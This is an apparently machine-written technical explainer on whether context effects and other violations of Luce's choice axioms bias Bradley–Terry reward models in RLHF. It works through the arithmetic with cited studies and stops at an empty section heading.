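# Do Violations of Choice Axioms Matter in Practice for Reward Learning?

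## The choice axioms, reward learning and the two positions

In reward learning, developers turn people's judgements of an AI system's outputs into a numerical score that they can then train the system to increase. For chatbots, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn many such picks into a score, developers need a mathematical model of how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, is a special case of a theory of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and it shares that theory's assumptions, or axioms. People in experiments violate some of these axioms, often in a predictable direction. How much this harms the scores is an open question.

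### From comparisons to a score

The scores are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train a reward model, which learns from comparisons to give each response to a prompt a single score. Finally, they tune the language model to produce responses that earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

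The comparisons enter at the middle stage. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which each query consists of a prompt and two responses, and an annotator marks the response they prefer. The choice set is the group of responses an annotator sees together when making one choice, so here it has two members.

Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference of their scores:

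P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 0.405 in A's favor gives 60%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Under the same formula, the odds of choosing A over B (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) are exp(r(A) − r(B)).

To fit the model, developers run both responses through a neural network that outputs a score for each. The formula converts the two scores into a probability for the choice the labeller made, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the current scores imply a 60% chance that the labeller picks A. The loss is then 0.51 if the labeller picked A and 0.92 if they picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all recorded choices, and so to find the scores that make those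 choices most likely. If 100 people compared the same two responses and 60 picked A, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be ln(60/40), or 0.405.

Real data sets are much sparser than that. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, where users had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. The network must therefore score responses from features of their text and apply what it learned from one comparison to similar responses. This helps when what it learned is correct, but an error tied to some feature, such as length, will spread to every response with that feature.

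Sun and colleagues also note that the formula assumes that every response has one fixed underlying utility, that each labeller perceives it with a personal deviation, and that the difference between two such deviations follows the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the value of A cannot depend on what it is compared with.

Labellers sometimes see more than two responses. Xu and colleagues mention tools in which a language model suggests several replies to a human agent who is helping a customer, and the agent's pick becomes training data. For such cases the multinomial logit extends Bradley–Terry. The probability of choosing A from a choice set S is

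P(A from S) = exp(r(A)) / (the sum of exp(r(X)) over every option X in S)

If the exponentials of three scores are 3, 2 and 1, the options are chosen 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. For full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model applies the same formula repeatedly, choosing first place from the whole set, then second place from the remaining options, and so on.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity

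Take the third option out of that example and the first two get 60% and 40%. Their odds are 3 to 2 with or without it. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), Luce's condition that the odds of choosing A over B are the same in every choice set that contains both. Formally, for any choice sets S and T that both contain A and B,

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T)

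The multinomial logit always satisfies IIA, because the probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio. Luce also proved the converse. As Yellott (1977) states it in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, if choice probabilities over all subsets of a group of options obey Luce's axiom, and none of them is exactly 0 or 1, then each option can be assigned a positive number, and its probability of being chosen from any set is its number divided by the set's total. The logarithms of those numbers are the scores. Across choice sets of different sizes, IIA and the logit formula are therefore equivalent, so a developer cannot drop IIA and keep the formula.

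Regularity is weaker. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there: for any A in S and any new option C,

P(A from S with C added) ≤ P(A from S)

The multinomial logit satisfies regularity because adding an option increases the denominator and so reduces every existing option's share. Many other models also satisfy it. If each person in a population has a fixed ranking and always chooses the highest-ranked option available, a new option can never increase the share of an existing one. Regularity therefore holds however varied the population's tastes, although IIA may fail badly.

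### Three context effects

A context effect occurs when the other options shown change how often people choose one option relative to another. Machine-learning papers often call the prompt "context", but here the word refers to the other options. The psychology and marketing literature describes three main context effects, which *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

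In the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when another option is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Suppose labellers split 50–50 between A, a thorough but long answer, and B, a short answer with a few gaps. Now add D, which is slightly longer than B and has more gaps. D is worse than B on both counts but better than A on length. If the shares become 40% for A, 57% for B and 3% for D, adding D has raised B's share. That violates regularity, and with it IIA, because the odds of B over A have risen from 1 to about 1.4.

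The compromise effect is a rise in how often people choose an option when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer a one-paragraph answer to a one-page answer. If a five-page answer is added, the shares might become 37%, 48% and 15%. The one-page answer rises from 45% to 48%, so regularity fails again. In a milder version, the shares become 40%, 42% and 18%. The one-page answer then falls from 45% to 42% but overtakes the one-paragraph answer, which violates only IIA. Pfannschmidt and colleagues define both the decoy and the compromise effect by the gain relative to the rival, which includes the milder cases, so a report of either effect does not by itself show that regularity failed.

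The similarity effect occurs when an option is chosen less often because a close substitute for it has been added. It is the oldest objection to Luce's axiom. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, with an example about a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. In the better-known transport version, as presented by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), the options are a train, a yellow bus and a red bus, and people split evenly between any two of them. When all three are available, IIA implies that each gets a third of the choices. But people who wanted the train have no reason to switch when a second bus is added, so the natural shares are 50% for the train and 25% for each bus. The odds of choosing the train over the red bus have doubled, which violates IIA. Regularity still holds because no option's share has risen.

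IIA fails in this example only because the population is mixed. No traveller is irrational, and each can have stable tastes. But no mixture of people with fixed rankings can produce a decoy effect that breaks regularity.

Kohli and Jedidi use Debreu's example to show that near-copies can even reverse the order of two options. If 60% of people choose A over B, adding a near-copy of A may leave A and its copy with 30% each while B keeps its 40%. B is then the most popular single option, although most people prefer A to B. Xu and colleagues argue that text is unusually prone to this because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. In their example, the guesses at someone's favourite pet are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and adding "feline" should not reduce the share choosing "dog".

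### What the model still implies for pairs

If every choice set has two members, IIA has nothing to bite on. Only one pair contains both A and B, so there is no second set in which to check their odds. It would be a mistake to conclude that the Bradley–Terry model then assumes nothing. It still gives each response one score, and so ties different pairs together. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and since odds are exponentials of gaps, odds multiply along a chain:

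odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a choice rate of 69.2%. This figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that each option has a single score, and the shape of the curve hardly affects it. Louis Thurstone's older model of 1927 uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and the chain formula that Yellott gives for it yields 69.4%.

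Suppose labellers choose A over C only 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three rates. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict about 57%, 57% and 63%. These scores still put the three responses in the right order, although every predicted probability is wrong.

The product rule also implies a weaker requirement called strong stochastic transitivity. It says that if A is chosen over B, and B over C, each at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, a rate of 62% for A over C would satisfy this condition but break the product rule, while 55% would break both. Terminology varies. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006), for instance, treats strong stochastic transitivity as equivalent to "independence from irrelevant alternatives", but it uses that name for a condition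 from Tversky and Russo that concerns the order of choice rates and is weaker than Luce's rule about odds.

Similarity between options can lead to violations of even the weaker condition. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give a well-known example with three options: a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the trip to Paris plus one dollar. People split evenly between Paris and Rome, and practically everyone takes Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris. By strong stochastic transitivity, practically everyone should then take Paris plus a dollar over Rome, but the split stays very near 50–50. The slides attribute this to people deciding on the aspects in which two options differ, since two trips to Paris differ only in the dollar. Similarly, a copy of a response with one typo corrected could beat the original almost every time, yet do no better than the original against a quite different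 answer. No third option is shown in these comparisons, so this is not a context effect as defined above, but one score per response still cannot represent it.

Raheja and Pochhi go further and hold that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different attributes dominate different comparisons, a cycle that no set of scores for the three options can fit.

Yellott proved that quite different models of the random element in choice can match Luce's axiom exactly on every pair but violate it on triples. A developer whose pairwise data fit Bradley–Terry perfectly has therefore learned little about how the same labellers would choose among four responses.

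### The two positions

One position is that violations of the choice axioms hardly matter for reward models. On this view, context effects shift choice rates by only a few percentage points, while label noise, meaning random error in recorded choices that is unrelated to the features of the responses, is much larger. Another premise is that most labelling uses pairs, so there is no third response that could act as a decoy, an extreme option or a near-duplicate.

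The premise about pairs is the most important, and would nearly be enough alone. Even Xu and colleagues, whose paper criticizes IIA in RLHF, concede that the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then tune the language model against it. The premise about noise supports less than it appears to, because whether an effect is smaller than the noise depends on the sample size. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 4.9 points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. A context effect of 3 points would be too small to detect in the smaller sample but about six standard errors in the larger one.

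The opposing position holds that context effects are a systematic bias, meaning an error in recorded choices that correlates with some feature of the responses. On this view, the error pushes choices in a predictable direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind will not average it out.

There is little doubt that violations of Luce's model can be systematic, which is how Gul and colleagues describe them in the empirical literature on choice. The link to features needs more argument, which is easiest to make for the similarity effect. Language models produce some kinds of answer more often than others, so a set of several samples will tend to hold near-copies of the common kind, and these split the vote. Xu and colleagues give the example of a set of three in which 60% of people like two interchangeable responses and 40% like the third, so the choice rates are 30%, 30% and 40%. As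 data accumulate, the fitted scores converge on values that put the minority's response ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Scores fitted to the same people's choices between pairs would put the majority's kind ahead by 0.41. Xu and colleagues also report such a reversal in reward models that they trained on sets of four responses. The argument does not supply a comparable mechanism for pairs, where the second position has to rely on failures of the product rule or on labellers who remember earlier responses.

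### Three tests of "matters"

The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because an effect can be both small and systematic. Both sides would then be right about the effect and could still disagree about whether it matters. Settling the dispute requires a standard for what matters and a baseline to measure against. A reasonable baseline is the reward model that the same people's choices would have produced if they had seen each pair of responses alone. This baseline is hard to dispute for similarity effects. It is more of a convention for decoy effects, since it is not obvious that people judge B more accurately without D beside it.

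One test is whether the learned order of responses changes, so that the reward model ranks B above A where the baseline ranks A above B. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, because any transformation of the scores that preserves the order still identifies the better response. By that standard, the chain above with three rates of 60% is harmless.

Another test is whether optimisation selects a different response. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a swap between two mediocre responses has no effect on the outcome. Tuning with a penalty is also sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores. In Raheja and Pochhi's formula for the ideal result, the tuned model's probability for a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of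 the penalty. With β at 0.5, a gap of 0.405 multiplies the starting odds of A over B by 2.25. If a context effect halves the gap, the multiplier drops to 1.5, and the chatbot will produce A less often even though A still scores higher than B.

The last test is whether the change persists when more labels are collected with the same choice sets and instructions. If the distance from the baseline shrinks towards zero, the change was sampling error, however large it looked at first. In the three-response example, the fitted gap goes from ln(3/2) in favour of the majority's kind to ln(4/3) against it, so the distance settles at ln 2, or about 0.69. In such a case, more labels will only make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise, and the remedy has to be to ask labellers differently or use a different model of choice.

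## When a broken axiom changes the learned reward and when it averages out

Label noise and context effects both make recorded choice rates differ from the rates that labellers' preferences alone would produce. Whether more labels fix this depends on how the errors relate to the responses. Errors that affect all responses equally shrink the differences between scores, but if the errors correlate with a feature of the responses, the reward model learns to raise or lower scores for that feature.

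### Random flips

Suppose a labeller prefers A to B with probability p, and a slip such as a wrong click reverses each recorded choice with probability e, whatever the responses are. The record then shows A if the labeller preferred A and did not slip, or preferred B and slipped:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2). While e is below one half, a response that wins most comparisons still wins most of them, and a higher true rate still gives a higher recorded rate. The distances from 50% all shrink by the same factor, but the score gaps do not. With e at 0.2:

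| True rate | Recorded rate | True score gap | Recorded score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

However good A is, the recorded gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, flips alone break the product rule of the Bradley–Terry model. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, each gap is recorded as 0.57, but the gap between A and C is recorded as 0.99 instead of their sum, 1.14. A failure of the product rule in comparison data therefore does not prove systematic bias. Flips preserve strong stochastic transitivity because they keep the choice rates in the same order and leave a 50% rate unchanged.

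*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from comparisons, proves that flipping labels independently with probability e multiplies the expected training signal by 1 − 2e without reducing the variance of each label. When each option is chosen about half the time, a developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision, or 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2. The developer needs fewer extra labels if labellers err mainly on near-ties, because comparisons with a large difference then keep almost their full weight.

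*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation of that milder kind. The researchers drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit. They suggest that such noise needs more samples to average out. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for errors near ties, so this was an easy case for it.

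Slips may also depend on which response comes first on the screen. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that randomly swapping the two responses turns these asymmetric label flips into symmetric ones. Its robustness guarantee holds for any flip rate below one half, but only for losses in which the penalties for a label and its opposite add up to a constant, which excludes the usual logistic loss.

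For text, the doubtful assumption is that e is the same for every pair. It probably holds for wrong clicks but probably not for misreadings, since a labeller is more likely to miss an error in a long technical answer than in a short one.

### Context effects that follow a feature

To describe a context effect, add a term c to the log-odds:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = r(A) − r(B) + c

The value of c depends on what else the labeller sees. A standard reward model has no such term, so training has to fit the choices with scores alone.

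Suppose first that c is unrelated to any feature of the responses. Let the true gap be 1, and let c be +1 in half of the choice sets and −1 in the other half. Labellers then choose A 88% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 0.80. As with flips, the estimate shrinks but keeps its sign. The shrinkage is negligible for an effect of realistic size, since the fitted gap is 0.99 when c is ±0.20.

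Now suppose that c goes with length. Let d be the difference in length between A and B in hundreds of words, and let the labellers truly value each extra hundred words at w = 0.10. Suppose also that the typical bad sample from a language model is a slightly worse version of the longer answer, so that it repeatedly acts as a decoy for long answers. If it adds 0.20 per hundred words in half of the choice sets and nothing in the rest, c rises by k = 0.10 on average for each hundred words. The model sees length but not the decoy, and its fitted weight is approximately

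fitted weight ≈ w + k = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20

The reward model gives length twice the weight that the labellers do, even in responses that no labeller saw next to a decoy. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Reward models use many correlated features, so the excess weight can be assigned to any feature correlated with the omitted term, not just length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly argues that correcting a reward model for length can push optimisation towards other features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

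In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how much of a deliberately added annotator bias a model learns in training. They signed pairs of responses with first names that signal a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards each favoured attribute was near 1.0 in log-odds. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. Training raised the model's probability of producing the favoured attribute from 0.5 to 0.96. Giving the bias its own parameter removed 81 to 95% of that shift. With real annotators from the MultiPref data set, the same method removed about half of the increase in response length that DPO caused.

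This bias comes from the annotators and appears in pairwise comparisons, so it is not a context effect. At 1.0, it is also five times the size of a shift from 50% to 55%. But it enters the log-odds in the same way as c, and the experiment confirms that the reward model learns such a term. The experiment also shows how tuning amplifies the bias. Like any other score gap, a bias b in the learned reward multiplies the tuned model's odds of showing the attribute by exp(b/β), which is 7.4 if b is 0.20 and the penalty β is as weak as 0.1.

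Ferrara and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the votes can determine whether people value an attribute or are merely biased towards it. If every annotator's bias towards the attribute rises by some amount and the reward for it falls by the same amount, the choice probabilities do not change. The same limit applies to the common practice of adding known features to the fit, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does with length and formatting in votes from the French chatbot arena Compar:IA. This isolates the effect of length, but part of that effect may be a sound preference for fuller answers. Context effects are easier to isolate in principle, because c changes with the choice set and r does not. Comparing votes on the same two responses with and without a third one can therefore separate c from r.

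Some biases average out because of how the comparisons are collected, even if the model omits them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model with a term for the judge's bias towards one position. The bias differed significantly between the features being judged, but allowing for this difference moved the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread, because each item had appeared almost equally often in both positions. The remaining shifts correlated strongly with the size of the bias (0.87), as one would expect if they came from the slight imbalance. Random ordering can average out position bias but not a decoy effect that favours long answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

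### Where the linear approximation stops

The formula w + k is accurate only where the logistic curve is nearly straight. A term of 0.20 moves a choice rate from 50% to 55%, but it moves 95% only to 95.9%. Choice rates in a data set of lopsided comparisons will therefore show little sign of the effect, even if c is as large as before. When c varies widely between choice sets, the shrinkage described above also mixes with the bias.

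The formula also assumes that c behaves like a difference between two scores. It may instead be circular, adding 0.20 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a linear version of the Bradley–Terry fit, which finds the score differences closest, in squared error, to the observed log-odds. If every pair has equal weight, each response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself. A context term therefore changes a response's score by the term's average over that response's comparisons. In the circular case, each response gains 0.20 once and loses 0.20 once, so the scores do not change, although the predictions for all three pairs are wrong.

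### When bias overtakes sampling error

A context effect that moves a choice rate from 50% to 55% biases the log-odds by ln(55/45), or 0.20. For a choice rate p, the standard error of a log-odds estimate from n labels is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which is about 2/√n when p is near 50%. The standard error is 0.40 with 25 labels, twice the bias. It falls to 0.20 with 100 labels, equal to the bias, and to 0.02 with 10,000 labels, a tenth of the bias.

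These are pooled labels, meaning all the comparisons that bear on the same estimate. A single pair of responses rarely gets 100 labels, but nearly every comparison helps estimate a reward model's weight on length, so that estimate can pass the threshold even if each response appears only once. If c follows no shared feature, the labels cannot be pooled, and the bias on any one pair may stay below its sampling error indefinitely.

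Combining the two errors gives a root-mean-square error of √(0.04 + 4/n), which is 0.45 with 25 labels, 0.28 with 100 and 0.21 with 1,000. Adding more labels cannot bring it below 0.20. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an error bound of the same form for a different problem, in which the learner computes its features from a wrong model of the environment. One term is the finite-sample error, and the other comes from the wrong features.

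With label noise, the bias still overtakes the standard error, but only after more labels. At a flip rate of 0.2, the shift from 50% to 55% becomes a shift from 50% to 53%, or 0.12 in log-odds, and the bias equals the standard error at about 280 labels instead of 100. How often the effect occurs matters more. If only one choice set in ten contains a suitable decoy, the average bias is about 0.02 and equals the standard error near 10,000 labels. Supporting a claim that context effects are small next to noise therefore requires the size of the effect, the share of choice sets in which it occurs, and the number of labels that bear on the affected feature.

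A low overall error rate does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which annotators record adverse events and the drug's true effect is 1.0. Labels from an annotator with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with higher overall accuracy made systematic errors, and their labels gave estimates further from the truth. One undercounted events among treated patients, which reduced the estimate to 0.37, and the other undercounted them in the control group, which raised it to 1.43.

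### What Bradley–Terry recovers in general

The argument so far has covered one feature at a time. A more general result applies to any influence on choice that is missing from the training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences "hidden context". This term is broader than "context effect" and includes the labeller's identity, mood and instructions.

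The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates against all the others must add up to the same total as its observed win rates. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so a response with a higher observed total must get a higher score. The proof doesn't depend on where the win rates come from.

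The example has three options and labellers with mixed tastes. 60% of labellers value option A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% value option B at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option C at 2. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A has the highest average value, and most labellers prefer it to each of the other options. But B's average win rate against the other two is 65% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first, and collecting more labels won't correct the ranking.

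These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. The reversal could not happen without this violation. When strong stochastic transitivity holds and A beats B, A does at least as well as B against every third response, so A also has the higher Borda count. Under the theorem's assumptions, a data set that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity can therefore break the product rule in every triple and still yield the right order.

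It also explains why flips must be unrelated to the responses. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. If A is hard to read and labellers flip a quarter of the choices that involve it, its win rates drop to 52.5% and 70%. A still beats both B and C more often than not, but its average win rate is now 61%, against 64% for B. Uniform flips could never reverse the order of the Borda counts, because they transform every count by the same increasing formula.

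The theorem assumes a finite list of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and freedom to give each response any score. Text labelling meets none of these conditions exactly. Uniform pairing matters most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fit minimises the average difference between true and predicted choice rates, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so choosing different pairs can change the result. In the example with values of 10, 3 and 2, a developer who collects only comparisons with C will place B ahead of A by 1.79, because B beats C more often than A does. A developer who collects only comparisons with A will place A first. If the Bradley–Terry model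 were true, both would recover the same scores.

Sampling both responses independently from one language model comes fairly close to the theorem's pairing, with common kinds of answer given more weight. Developers depart from that pairing if they compare outputs from different models or discard near-ties.

A reward network cannot assign an arbitrary score to each response, because it computes scores from its representation of the text. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the resulting loss into two parts. One arises when the representation treats different responses as the same. The other comes from inconsistencies such as cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the three log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The score differences around any cycle add up to zero, so no set of scores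 can match all three log-odds.

A better representation reduces only the first part. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail in experiments on two data sets of ratings and one of chatbot comparisons. This must result from limits on the data or on the scores allowed, since a model with a richer representation need not use the extra detail.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned reward ranks responses by average value if hidden influences add a random amount to each response's value, and these amounts are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Text seems unlikely to satisfy this condition in general. Near-copies share whatever makes a particular person like them, so their amounts are not independent. People also disagree more about a joke or a political answer than about a unit conversion, so the amounts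 do not all have the same distribution. No method can recover average value from comparisons in every case. For example, an option worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half has an average value of 1, while an option worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half has an average value of −1, yet each is preferred to an option worth 0 by 50% of people.

The same researchers measured the effect of a hidden instruction on a real reward model. They trained versions of Llama 2 on labels for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. In the original data the type of prompt revealed the instruction, so they hid it by using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of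 pairs, the model trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. These results show that unrecorded causes of choice can affect the reward model. They do not indicate how large a context effect would be, because switching the criterion of judgement is a far stronger influence than a decoy.

### How far a wrong model of the labeller can mislead

None of this settles whether a small error in the model of choice could cause a large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for demonstrations, where a learner watches someone act and infers what they want. Their negative theorem applies when actions are continuous. For any data set and any tolerance, however small, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by less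 than the tolerance in KL divergence, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

The construction raises the probability of tiny intervals around exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The construction also does not carry over directly to comparisons. A labeller choosing between two responses has only two possible actions, so a large bias cannot be confined to a tiny interval.

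Their positive theorem requires strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount m. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/m) × average KL divergence

Hong and colleagues assume this curvature for both the true and the assumed behaviour, but with unlimited data the assumed model's curvature is enough. It implies that, under the assumed model, the fitted reward explains the choices better than the true reward does, by at least m/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. No model can explain the choices better than the true probabilities, whose advantage over the true reward under the assumed model is exactly the KL divergence, so the fitted reward's advantage is at most that divergence.

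The bound is nearly exact in the worked example. The divergence between rates of 55% and 50% is 0.005, and the curvature of the logistic model near 50% is 0.25. The squared error is then at most 8 × 0.005, or 0.04, so the error is at most 0.20. A mild context effect therefore cannot produce a catastrophic error in a simple Bradley–Terry fit, but the bound is still consistent with the full bias of 0.20, and collecting more labels does not tighten it.

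Reward models for text meet the curvature condition only in part. The condition holds if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the comparisons vary in every feature, and the choice rates stay away from 0% and 100%. At a score gap of 5, the curvature is only 0.0066, which makes the bound 38 times looser than at a gap of zero. The condition fails for the parameters of a network trained end to end. The divergence is also an average over the training data, so it may be small even if the model is badly wrong about a rare kind of response that becomes common under later optimisation. The paper's experiments are encouraging, since small divergences went with small reward errors in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one test with data from ten people, but none of them used comparisons of text.

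The simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) look less reassuring. The simulated people made systematic planning errors, such as ignoring distant rewards, but the learner modelled them as noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. For a single choice, this model is the multinomial logit. The learner often ended up with a worse estimate of the reward than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they do not take a larger, more distant one into account. The learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

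Part of the contrast with Hong and colleagues arises because Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the probability it assigned to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They also included extreme degrees of irrationality. Their result on wrong models comes from simulations, since the paper's two propositions cover only how much behaviour can reveal when the learner models it correctly. The size of their effect should not carry over to labelling, because choosing between two finished texts involves no planning over many steps.

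Their finding about approximate corrections may be more useful. A learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better in many cases than one that assumed noise. The worked example also suggests that a partial correction helps. If a developer removes only 0.12 of a context effect of 0.20, the remaining bias of 0.08 stays below the standard error until about 625 labels.

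## Decoy, compromise and similarity effects in controlled experiments

The worked examples in the previous section used an invented context effect that moves a choice rate from 50% to 55%, a shift of 0.20 in log-odds. Psychologists and marketing researchers have measured real context effects since the 1970s, mostly in choices among consumer products or geometric shapes. Some of the measured shifts are more than five times as large, some are zero, and some are about twice as large in the opposite direction. Much of this variation seems to come from how the experimenters presented the options.

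### The first decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. In one beer problem, the first six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and the second cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40, so it was worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second. Researchers call the option that is clearly better than the decoy the target, and the other option the competitor.

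Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. Hardly anyone chose the decoy itself, so the increase violated regularity as well as IIA. The share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product, target and decoy. Each combination compared about 100 choices made without a decoy with 33 to 40 made with one. The standard error for each is therefore nearly 10 points, so the averages are more informative than any single combination.

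The size of the effect depended on which attribute made the decoy worse than the target. Decoys that were worse on the target's weak attribute, like the beer with the rating of 40, added 13 points. Decoys that were worse on the target's strong attribute, such as a beer of quality 50 at $2.20, added 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Decoys that were worse on both added 8.

The effect was smaller when the same people faced both versions. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Its odds against the competitor were 1.11 and 1.35, a difference of 0.20 in log-odds. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

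### All three effects in one task

Context effects also appear in tasks that don't depend on personal taste. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) showed students three rectangles and asked which had the largest area. Height and width replaced price and quality, and the target and the competitor had equal areas. Each student completed 720 trials, some of which were fillers with a correct answer.

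In the decoy experiment, 53 students chose the target 51% of the time and the competitor 46%. In the similarity experiment, 62 students chose the rectangle without a close substitute 37% of the time and the one with a substitute 32%. In the compromise experiment, 63 students chose the middle rectangle 42% of the time and the extreme one 40%, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). Each gap is about twice the shift away from an even split, because moving one choice from the less popular option to the more popular one widens the gap by two. In log-odds, the effects are about 0.10 for decoy, 0.15 for similarity and 0.05 for compromise.

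These effects are small compared with the earlier results that Trueblood and colleagues collect. In a 1989 study of consumer goods by Itamar Simonson, a decoy raised the target's share from 50% to 65%. In a 2012 experiment in which people drew inferences from evidence, the corresponding gaps were 17 points for the decoy effect, 21 for similarity and 10 for compromise. One suggested reason for the difference is that people chose quickly, since other experiments found that decoy and compromise effects grow with deliberation time. If that holds for text, a labeller who weighs the responses carefully may be more prone to these two effects than one who skims.

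### The dispute of 2014

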